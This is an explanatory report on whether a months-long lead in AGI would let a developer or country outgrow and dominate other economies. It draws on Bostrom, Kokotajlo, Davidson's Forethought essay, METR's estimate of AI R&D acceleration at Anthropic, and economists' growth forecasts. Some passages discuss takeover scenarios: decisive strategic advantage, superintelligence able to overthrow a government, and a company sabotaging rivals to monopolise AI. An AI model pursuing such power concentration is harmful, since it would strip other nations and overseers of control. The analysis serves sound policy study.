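# Whether a short lead in AGI would let its developer dominate other nations' economies, and how a coalition of countries could close the gap

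## The question and its background

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do essentially all the economically valuable work that people can do. Nobody has built it. Several companies are trying, most of them in the United States and China, and one of them may well succeed some months before the others. Most countries have no such company. The first developer, or the country that hosts it, could then put very large numbers of artificial workers into research, engineering, finance and administration while other companies and countries still depended on people.

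Researchers disagree about how much that head start would be worth. Technological leads have usually faded. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a short article that shares its title and author with a study by RAND, an American research institute, gives the examples of Britain's monopoly on industrial machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors, which both eroded as other countries imitated the leader. A lead in AGI might fade too. It might instead grow until rivals could no longer catch up, because AI can do the research that produces better AI, and because an economy that manufactures its own workers can use its output to make more of them. It is also unclear whether countries without their own AGI developer could pool enough money, chips and talent to stay close to the leader.

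### Terms

Writers define AGI differently. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for systems that match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work, which excludes physical work. It adds that some researchers prefer other terms, such as "transformative AI". The exclusion of physical work matters a lot for economic questions. AI that does only cognitive work can design a factory, but building it still takes workers, machines and raw materials, and most of the world's supply of these lies outside any one country.

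A lead is the time a follower needs to reach what the leader can do now. Leaders and followers can be companies, countries or blocs. A lead in time differs from a gap in size. If two economies both double every year and one is a year ahead, the lead stays at one year and the richer economy stays twice as large, but the absolute difference between them doubles every year. An argument that confuses these three measures can go badly wrong.

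Compute is the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI. It limits how many copies of a model can work at once, so a country with more compute can get more work from the same model. Diffusion is the spread of knowledge and technology from their developers to others through sale, publication, imitation, theft or employees changing jobs. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Middle powers, such as Canada, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the members of the European Union, are countries with substantial wealth or technology but no frontier AI developer of their own.

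### Capability, output and power

People who talk about winning the AI race may mean leading in capability, leading in economic output, or having power over other countries. A country could lead in capability without leading in output, and could lead in output without gaining power over other countries.

A lead in capability means that the leader's best model can do things that no follower's model can. Turning that lead into economic output also takes compute to run the model at scale, electricity, firms that reorganise their work around it and, for anything physical, factories. The RAND author illustrates the difference between capability and output with the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in January 2025 released a model, R1, that appeared to match the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Such efficiency can close a gap in capability, but it does not by itself close a gap in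 how widely an economy uses AI, and it does nothing about a gap in data centres. A country could also trail slightly in capability and still come out ahead economically by using AI more widely and building infrastructure faster, and the author regards China as a plausible candidate.

Economic output is also not the same as power, an objection that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised early in a comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group. He pointed out that a team with a billion-dollar budget could become 10,000 times more productive and still account for only a modest fraction of world output. Christiano also thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to take everybody else's. Governments have armies and tax collectors, which makes a rich firm without either a tempting target. The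 objection is weaker for a large country, which has its own army, than for a company.

The question involves two steps, from capability to economic output and from output to power. Much of the literature covers only the first. The RAND model, for instance, tracks income gaps between two blocs and leaves out military power, alliances and third countries.

### From strategic to economic advantage

The debate goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages great enough to let a project take control of the world. He thought that whether one project could gain such an advantage depended almost entirely on the speed of the takeoff, the passage from human-level AI to AI far above it. If the takeoff lasted days or weeks, the first project would finish before a second began, whereas over decades several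 projects would go through it at the same time and none would get far ahead.

One of Bostrom's intermediate cases is close to the situation people now worry about. In it, the transition takes a year, and the leader starts six months before its nearest rival. For the first nine months, people do most of the work of improving the system. The system then does most of that work itself, and makes more progress in the last three months than in the first nine. When the leader finishes, the follower is only at month six, three months away from its own rapid phase. The leader's six-month head start has become an overwhelming lead, even though the two projects overlapped for half of the transition.

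That story depends on a burst of acceleration at the end. Many readers doubted there would be one. They expected gradual progress shared by many firms, with rivals always close behind the leader. Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in 2019 that gradual progress could still produce a decisive strategic advantage. He reasoned that during the Industrial Revolution, a technological lead of 30 years was probably enough to overpower everyone else. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, the lead needed shrinks to between about four months and three years. Technology companies often have leads of that length, and a company that kept its discoveries secret might keep its lead for the few years that mattered.

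Kokotajlo later found a mistake in that last step and withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). The mistake was to confuse a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Kokotajlo compares the developers to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This is the case where every developer keeps all its discoveries secret. If the leader instead makes only a tenth of its new discoveries in-house and takes the rest from what everybody publishes, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars equally and supplying most of their acceleration. The distance still grows a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks sharply.

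A developer that contributes only a small part of the world's progress has a harder time keeping its lead when that progress accelerates. Kokotajlo concluded that holding a three-year lead through a period of such acceleration would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century. The exception was a single corporation that did about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, which would probably be enough to keep its lead. On this reasoning, the leader's share of all relevant research matters at least as much as how many months it is ahead, and a company that automates its own research in secret could raise that share quickly.

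In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner brought a more military version of the argument to a wide audience. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he compared superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to the atomic bomb, and predicted that those who had it would completely dominate those who did not. His argument links AI capability directly to power and depends little on economic effects.

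In August 2025, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published Tom Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* Davidson asked whether a country could reach Bostrom's threshold through growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaching international norms. He tentatively concluded that the leading country probably could if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He set aside the possibility that other states would use force to prevent this, which is a large assumption because the growth would take time and everybody could watch it happen.

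RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (February 2026), the latest version of the idea, defines its title as a situation in which asymmetries between leader and follower widen over time and progressively limit the follower's ability to contest the leader's position. Bostrom's term refers to a level of advantage already reached, whereas RAND's refers to how the gap is changing. Under RAND's definition, a country ten times richer than its rival has no decisive economic advantage if the gap is closing, while a country only slightly ahead may have one if each year's gains produce larger gains the next year and the rival cannot break the cycle. This makes the concept more useful for policy, because a follower can in principle notice the trend while there is still time to act. It also makes the concept harder to apply, because a gap that widens for two years may be the start of runaway growth or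 an ordinary boom.

### Who is ahead in December 2026

The strongest publicly available models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. The leading laboratories also have stronger unreleased models, so comparisons of public models may understate the gap. No middle power has a model at the frontier. At the end of 2025, Negele and colleagues estimated that European developers were 6 to 12 months behind and that Europe hosted only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

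### When AGI might arrive

The most closely watched forecasts predict when AI systems will do the work of AI research, rather than when AGI will arrive, because everything after research automation might come quickly. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, gives the AI Futures Project's latest estimates. Its main milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", which a company has, roughly, when it would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. All the forecasters now think this will likely happen in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and so able to automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028.

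Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of the superhuman researcher before 2029 at only 50%. An estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, influenced them most. METR judged that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times. In their own model, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4%, even on the most aggressive settings.

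This relies heavily on one estimate about one company, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues could not determine why their model had missed it. However, some of their cruder methods give fairly close dates without using METR's estimate. Extending Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research AI now handles gives late 2027, and extending what staff report about their productivity gives mid-2028. The group's dates have been moving earlier all year. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that replaces human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

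Others outside the group have come to similar views. Christiano, who was sceptical in 2014, now sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down, according to Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). The change is smaller than it looks, because his earlier doubts always allowed for one exception, a rapid and unexpected jump in what AI could do. Patel, a podcaster who spent much of the past two years arguing that AI models lacked basic learning abilities, expects superintelligence by 2030, according to *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). A year ago, Negele and colleagues thought AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or potentially earlier.

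Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is the most prominent dissenter of the past month. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a conversation with Kokotajlo that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave a chance of around 20% that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

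Kokotajlo and Erdil differ mainly over whether AI can keep improving itself without more hardware. Kokotajlo expects that AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips and data will keep finding better methods, and that each improvement will speed up the search for the next. Erdil accepts that this feedback loop exists but doubts it would last long. If it did, Erdil suggested, it might produce something like ten years of progress in six months. A follower six months behind at the start of that period would end it behind by ten years of ordinary progress. If the loop fizzled out, the same follower would be behind by about six months of ordinary progress.

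## What a lead of a few months is worth

The value of a six-month lead depends on how much the leader gains in that time. The gain is very small in an ordinary economy but would be enormous in one that doubled every month. AI research is the activity most likely to start growing that fast, because the AI it produces can do more AI research.

### The arithmetic of delay

If two economies follow the same path six months apart, the follower's output today equals the leader's output six months ago, so the leader is ahead by its last six months of growth. That makes the leader about 1.5% larger if output grows 3% a year, and 41% larger if output doubles every year.

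In both cases the ratio stays constant for as long as the growth rate does. In general, the leader's output is larger by a factor of 2 raised to the power *d*/*τ*, where *d* is the delay and *τ* is the time output takes to double. The exponent is the number of doublings that fit into the delay.

| Output doubles every | Leader's output, relative to a follower six months behind |
|---|---|
| 23 years (3% a year) | 1.015 times |
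| year | 1.41 times |
| three months | 4 times |
| month | 64 times |
| two weeks | about 8,000 times |

To produce 99% of the two economies' combined output, the leader's economy would have to double between six and seven times in the six months, or about once every four weeks. Countries have recently doubled their output roughly every 30 years, according to Davidson's essay for Forethought. Davidson tentatively finds it plausible that, at the limit of technology, both cognitive labour and physical infrastructure could double in weeks.

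### When growth itself speeds up

The ratio is not constant if the growth rate keeps rising. The simplest case is hyperbolic growth, in which output is proportional to 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the current date and *T* is a fixed future date. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. An economy four years from *T* doubles in two years, then in one year, then in six months. Forethought uses this curve for economies that grow faster as they get larger, because they turn their output into more AI workers.

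A follower on the same path with a delay of *d* has output proportional to 1/(*T* − *t* + *d*), so the ratio of the leader's output to the follower's is (*T* − *t* + *d*)/(*T* − *t*). This ratio grows even though the delay stays constant, as with Kokotajlo's two cars on the motorway. If the delay is six months, the ratio rises from 1.1 five years before *T* to 2 at six months before and 11 at about 18 days (0.05 years) before.

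Most of the divergence comes shortly before *T*. Five years before *T*, the leader's economy would be 10% larger than the follower's and growing at about 20% a year, which would look to the follower like a strong boom. By the time the leader's economy was twice as large, only six months would remain until *T*.

The formula gives infinite output at *T*, but any real economy would first run into limits, such as the energy supply or the time it takes to build a machine. The lead then depends on the kind of limit. If growth settles at some fastest possible pace, the ratio between the two economies settles at the value in the table for that doubling time. If the shortest possible doubling time were one year, the leader would end up only 41% ahead, even after years of acceleration. If it were one month, the leader would end up 64 times larger. If growth stops because resources run out, the follower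 reaches the same ceiling six months later and the gap closes, unless the leader has used those months to take the resources or obstruct the follower.

### How AI speeds up AI research

Building a frontier model takes engineering, such as writing code and running training, and research, which means choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company has handed this work to AI in stages. Early chatbots supplied snippets of code. Later systems wrote whole files, and current ones run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other AI agents. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code added to its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

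AI has taken over less of the research, but it is improving there too. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI system and asks it to make that code run faster. In May 2025 the best model made the code run three times as fast on average, and in April 2026 a newer one made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

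In a more open-ended project, AI agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and the best possible result in about a week. The agents closed 97%, with 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

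AI does part of the research, which creates a feedback loop. The laboratory finds improvements sooner, so the next model is better and can do more of the research or do it faster. The model after that arrives sooner still.

Suppose the leader's research speeds up tenfold while a follower six months behind still relies on people. Over the next six months, the leader makes as much progress as would have taken five years at the old pace. The follower only reaches the point where the leader's speed-up began, so it is now five years behind at that pace. If it then automates its own research and gets the same speed-up, it can cover that distance in six months, so the leader's lead is still six months. Until the follower catches up to that point, however, the leader has far more capable AI. For comparison, in two years Anthropic's models went from software tasks that take a person about four minutes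 to tasks that take 12 hours.

### How large the speed-up is so far

Estimates of the speed-up range from slightly above 1x to about 12x, largely because they measure different things. The highest estimates are for the work of individual staff. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Its engineers were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would have bothered with before.

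People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an early 2025 METR trial, open-source developers did some tasks with AI and others without it. They thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the problem with self-assessment remains. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

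How much faster AI itself is improving is a more useful measure of what a lead is worth. Until recently, forecasts of this speed-up were low. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group now expected smaller speed-ups along the way. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

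Anthropic's own estimates were higher. In August 2026, the company publicly reported a significant speed-up, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of that report had a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 still placed the models well below the company's human researchers and engineers, and described their effect on research speed as in line with current trends. Later that month, the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 for another model, Opus 5.5.

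METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt to measure how much AI R&D has sped up. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. The public part of their case relies on Anthropic's version of an index that puts models' benchmark scores on a single scale. According to a news site's summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, a six-month lead amounts to nearly a year of progress at the old pace.

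This figure is uncertain. Other analyses of the same data give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. The index covers well-specified tasks, and its link to broader usefulness is unclear. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI based on evidence that the public cannot see. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

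A forum user, dprkay (2026), found in *dprkay's Shortform* that a one-time jump in progress followed by a milder acceleration, to 1.63 times the old rate, also fits the data quite well. Mowshowitz notes that, on public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with the arrival of Mythos, and then continued at its old rate. Anthropic's unreleased models, which METR included, rule out a jump with no acceleration afterwards.

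AI progress can also accelerate without AI contributing to the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted straight lines, hyperbolas and other curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the measures and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

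A real speed-up of between 1.3 and 2 times seems likely at Anthropic, the one company that an outside group has examined closely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

### Why doubling progress takes much more than double the work

A twofold speed-up, though smaller than the tenfold one in the example above, implies much more than a twofold change in how fast people work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why, step by step. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

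AI improves through more training compute and through better software, meaning methods that get more out of the same compute. Compute has not been growing faster than before, so all the extra progress must come from software. For overall progress to go twice as fast, software progress has to go three times as fast if the two used to contribute equally, or two and a half times as fast if software contributed two-thirds. Cotra allows for some causes other than AI and uses a range of two to three.

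Better software in turn takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, using a standard economic formula called a Cobb-Douglas function. The rate of discovery then rises with the square root of the amount of work, so doubling or tripling the rate takes four to nine times as much work. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes a growing amount of work. Cotra's final figure is about ten times, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

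By the same arithmetic, the tenfold example is far off. On Cotra's assumptions, if compute kept growing as before, software progress would have to run roughly 15 to 19 times faster for overall progress to run ten times faster. Researchers' work would therefore have to speed up by a factor of 200 to 360, far more than ten, even before accounting for diminishing returns. Large numbers of AI researchers working around the clock might achieve that.

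### What could hold progress back

**Compute for experiments.** A new training method is worth little until somebody has tested it, and testing requires chips. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) argues that if the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast, the bomb would not have taken half as long. Cotra's formula is fairly favorable to faster thinking, because it assumes that more thinking can always make up for fewer experiments, even if it takes much more. If the two are harder to substitute for each other, the benefit of faster thinking reaches a limit. In the extreme case, where every advance takes a fixed number of experiments, researchers who think a hundred times faster would spend the time they save waiting for chips.

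People usually reply that AI can also get more out of each chip. If it makes training code run twice as fast, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments. The 52-fold result is encouraging, but it came from code for a small model, and a laboratory's main training code presumably has much less waste. AI could also choose better experiments. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had steered a research session in an unhelpful direction, and asked its models what to do next. Its best model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time by April 2026. Because the test included only moments when the researcher had gone wrong, it does not show that AI has better judgement in general.

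*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against an imminent compute limit, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot tell how METR reached this view.

**Diminishing returns to ideas.** *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025), a RAND study, reviews work showing that in many fields each researcher now produces less progress than researchers used to. AI adds researchers, but the problems they face also get harder, so whether progress speeds up depends on how fast the difficulty rises.

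Suppose that AI does all the research and that its first doubling in research speed takes a year. If the next doubling requires 1.5 times as much work, the AI, now twice as fast, finishes it in nine months. The one after that takes about seven months, and progress accelerates much like the hyperbola above. If each doubling instead requires three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, and later ones take longer still. The doublings speed up only if each requires less than twice as much work as the one before. Nobody has measured this well enough to say whether that is true of AI research.

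Research productivity may fall more slowly for AI than it has for humans. Sytsma cites a finding that the average researcher's ability fell by roughly 48% as the research workforce expanded, which could explain about half of the measured decline in productivity. Copies of an AI model do not get less able as their number grows. Anthropic also says that most AI progress comes from many small improvements, the kind of work its models already do well.

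Faster AI research does not by itself produce more power stations or factories. Economists have long argued that growth depends on whatever remains hard to automate. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones found in 2019 that AI could sharply increase innovation, but that bottlenecks, including stages that still need people, might cap growth. William Nordhaus concluded in 2021 that runaway growth was not imminent.

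Sytsma estimated the range by simulating the economy from 2025 to 2045, first assuming that AI remains a tool for human workers and then that it can replace them and copy itself. Under the second assumption, the economy grows an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster, at about 4–6% a year. At 5% growth, a six-month head start would put the leader only 2.5% ahead of its follower. In simulations where AI makes up at least 90% of the research workforce, growth is 25 or more percentage points faster by 2045. At the lower end of that range, the same head start would still put the leader only about 13% ahead. In a few simulations, the economy ends up several orders of magnitude larger.

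So a lead could put a developer years ahead in capability while adding very little to national income, at least at first. People who expect fast growth argue that the AI would also design robots and run the factories that make them, which would eventually remove the physical bottleneck. This is plausible in the long run, but every step involves building something, and a follower six months behind has time to start building too.

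A short lead is worth less if firms are slow to adopt AI. Companies have to change how they work before AI raises their output much. If that takes several years, a follower may have an equivalent model before most of the leader's firms have made full use of theirs. Anthropic thinks today's models are still at an early stage of spreading through the economy. But its own annualised revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, which suggests that customers are not waiting long to adopt them. AI laboratories also adopt their own models at once, so a leader's capabilities could get far ahead while the wider economy was still learning to use an older model.

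### The dispute over compute

The central disagreement is over how far AI progress can accelerate while the supply of chips grows at its normal rate. Cotra and the AI Futures Project expect each speed-up to help produce the next. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, takes a similar view and had expected results like METR's. Anthropic considers a scenario in which a shortage of chips or energy, or AI's lack of judgement, stalls the trend, but thinks it unlikely because none of its measurements has begun to flatten. Erdil, by contrast, doubts that speed-ups would keep producing further speed-ups for long without more hardware.

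METR's result was higher than most forecasters expected, which has strengthened the case for rapid acceleration. But if Cotra is right that researchers now get through about ten times as much work, that increase has only doubled progress, which is roughly what someone who expects compute to limit progress would predict. Someone who expects an explosion can answer that the tenfold increase came within a year or two and that the next one may come faster.

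The coming year should provide a test. If researchers' productivity keeps rising but models still improve at only about twice the old rate, scarce compute or harder ideas must be offsetting the gains. If models start improving at three or four times the old rate, the feedback is outweighing those constraints.

If progress holds steady at twice its old pace, a developer six months behind lags by what used to be a year of progress, which is uncomfortable but familiar. If the pace reached ten times the old one, the same six months would equal five years. And if compute turns out to set the pace, a follower's prospects depend heavily on how many chips it has.

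## Whether one country or company could outgrow the rest

A country could have an advantage because of the size of its economy, as well as from an early start. If larger economies grow faster, the largest one pulls further ahead every year, even if every country gets AGI on the same day. Davidson develops this idea in an essay for Forethought and then looks for what could prevent this.

### Why a larger economy might grow faster

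Today, an economy can use its output to make more machines but not more workers. A firm that doubles its machines without hiring anyone gets less than twice the output, so investment alone runs into diminishing returns. AGI with capable robots would remove that limit, because an economy could also use its output to add labour, in the form of chips and robots. The added labour would produce more output, which would pay for more chips and robots.

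That loop alone would make growth fast but steady. Growth accelerates if some of the new labour also does research, because better technology makes each machine more productive, so the next doubling takes less time. In a review of the theory, the economists Trammell and Korinek find that machines able to make more machines would be enough to raise the growth rate dramatically. Automating research would speed this up, but might not be enough without automated production.

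Davidson plots the result with a hyperbolic curve, the solution of the equation

dY/dt = kY²

where *Y* is a country's output and *k* is a constant. Dividing both sides by *Y* gives a growth rate of *kY*, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Starting from an output of *Y*₀, the economy follows

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

and output becomes infinite at *t* = 1/(*kY*₀), which comes sooner for a larger economy.

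If two economies have outputs of 30 and 20, and *k* is 1/900, the larger one at first grows at 3.3% a year and the smaller at 2.2%, which would look like an ordinary difference between two countries.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 60 | 30 | 2 |
| 27 | 300 | 50 | 6 |
| 29.7 | 3,000 | 59 | 51 |

The smaller economy reaches 30 in year 15, so it follows the same curve as the larger one, 15 years behind. A difference in size works like a long delay, so Davidson's argument requires less rapid growth than one about a six-month lead. At today's growth of 3% a year, an economy that is 50% larger is 14 years ahead. If both economies later doubled every two years, the leader would be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times larger. It would produce over 99% of their combined output without either economy ever doubling in a month.

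All this assumes that each country grows only from its own resources, without trading or copying anything.

### The need for half the world's output

Countries do trade, so a country's growth also depends on what its partners produce. The United States has about 25% of world output. If every country had AGI and the others traded freely among themselves, they would form an economy three times as large and outgrow the US. Davidson doubts that the US could avoid this by making clever deals with individual members of the bloc, because its share of world output would shrink towards zero without trade, leaving it in a weak bargaining position, and because trade has not given it a majority of world output in the past hundred years.

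A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could plausibly give the US that share, and uses Britain as the precedent. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. The US share is already 25%, so an eightfold rise would take it past 100%. Davidson instead multiplies the ratio of US output to the rest of the world's by eight. That ratio is now about 1 to 3, so it would become 8 to 3, giving the US a little over 70% of world output. The same calculation gives China two-thirds.

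One country could mathematically outgrow the rest, but Britain is a weak precedent. It took four centuries to multiply the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's by eight, and other countries still produced 92% of world output at the end. To achieve the same increase during a six-month head start, a country would have to double its output every two months, or every eight months with a two-year head start.

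A bloc could start out with a majority of world output. By Davidson's figures, the US, the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce just over half, but they would lose that majority if Canada left.

### What it would cost to stop trading

No country makes everything it needs. Chips are the standard example, since essential steps in making them take place in many countries. If the US stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about building chipmaking machines before it could make more advanced chips.

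Davidson accepts that the loss would be large and supposes that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards. The loss might also be brief, because recovery takes about 1.6 doublings, which is 19 months if output doubles every year and 11 days if it doubles every week. At 3% growth, recovery would take 37 years, so a leader would have good reason to delay the break until growth was very fast.

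This reply depends on both sides losing about the same proportion of their output. If a leader with 60% of world output lost two-thirds of it while the rest of the world lost only half, the two would be equal in size. That could easily happen to a country that leads in AI but buys much of its machinery abroad. The outcome depends on whether the leader relies more on foreign factories than other countries rely on its AI.

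Davidson thinks a gradual separation is more likely than a sudden one. With a gradual separation, the leader's output would grow more slowly for a while but never fall. The leader might not have to separate if it could use the threat of doing so to win trade terms that preserved its advantage.

### Whether the winners would stay together

Suppose 100 people each control an equal share of the world economy. If 51 of them form a trading bloc, they can outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who expects this might refuse to join the first bloc.

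Davidson replies that members might accept the risk, as people do when they join a coup, or might use AI to make binding promises not to split again. He finds two other replies more convincing. A shared ideology, such as democracy, could hold a bloc together, and a single country's government can stop part of its economy from breaking away.

The reply about government applies only to a country that has a majority by itself, and no country has one now. A bloc of allies would have to rely on ideology or binding promises instead. Its smaller members would have the most to fear from a second round, and with a margin of about one percentage point, the bloc would lose its majority if many of them left.

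### Resources that nobody owns yet

The second argument in the Forethought essay is that a country could claim resources that nobody controls, above all the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. A country that seized all the unclaimed resources in the solar system would control over 99.9% of the total.

A leader could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming most of the solar system. Suppose better technology has given it 90% of world output. Technology eventually reaches physical limits, so the others will catch up. But if the leader has used its industry to claim 90% of the solar system by then, it will keep that advantage.

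Expanding into space would not necessarily increase the lead. A country with 60% of world output might be able to claim only about 60% of the new resources, especially if other countries understood what was at stake and raced to claim their own. To get a larger share, the leader would need a winner-takes-all effect, such as a decisive benefit from arriving first, or a credible promise to respect other countries' sovereignty that persuaded them not to compete. Davidson thinks such effects are plausible but does not try to settle the question. Without them, the leader would first have to outgrow the rest of the world on Earth.

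### Whether a single company could do it

A company would start from a much smaller base than a country. In Davidson's scenario, it first gets a monopoly on frontier AI. It might do this by automating its research before anyone else and using its better models to attract investment and buy most of the world's AI chips. It might also lobby for favourable rules or even sabotage its rivals. It would then control nearly all of the world's cognitive labour, because its AI could do far more of it than people can.

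A company that led in AI would still own very little of the world's productive physical capital, which Davidson puts at about $400 trillion, or four years of world output. Nobody can buy that much, so the company would have to build its own before a rival caught up in AI. Suppose it acquires $1 trillion of robots and factories and has nine months left before that happens. Its capital would grow to $512 trillion, more than the rest of the world has, if it doubled every month, but to only about $1.7 trillion if it doubled once a year.

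Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, say that demand for robots that could replace manual workers cheaply would be almost unlimited. But robots are physical objects and can't be copied like software. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, tentatively estimate that with abundant AI labour and today's physical technology, the stock would double in about a year.

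They expect later doublings to be faster, because manufacturers get better at making things with practice. From experience in other industries, they guess that the stock of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. If that took three doublings, their figure for the economy as a whole, a stock that began by doubling every year would need more than five years to reach doubling every six weeks. If it took only one, the stock would need 21 months. Both are longer than the nine months the company has. The eventual limit on the growth rate may be far higher, since fruit fly populations can double in days, but the company has to get near that limit before its monopoly ends.

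Davidson at first bet against monthly doubling, thinking it would have to begin immediately after AGI. In a later addition to the essay, Davidson now thinks the relevant AI is the one that exists just after a software intelligence explosion, a burst of self-improvement that comes from better software alone. Such AI might design machinery that grows much faster, which makes the company's success more plausible. The company would still need between eight and nine doublings before a rival had comparable AI.

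The essay concludes that a company could plausibly outgrow the rest of the world but probably would not. A company is easier to coordinate than a country and could more easily refuse sales that would help others catch up. However, its government would have strong security reasons to intervene, because industry on that scale can also make weapons.

### Why most economists expect much slower growth

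*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the general public. The median forecast in every group was that the US economy would grow by 2.5% a year, slightly faster than the roughly 2% that government agencies and private forecasters typically project.

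The surveyed economists also considered a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. They gave it a 14% chance on average, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Even in that scenario, they expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050. At that rate, a six-month lead amounts to 1.7% of output.

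The 14% dates from before much of this year's acceleration and is probably too low now. The 3.5% is harder to dismiss because it already assumes rapid progress. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about long-run growth mainly because they disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive.

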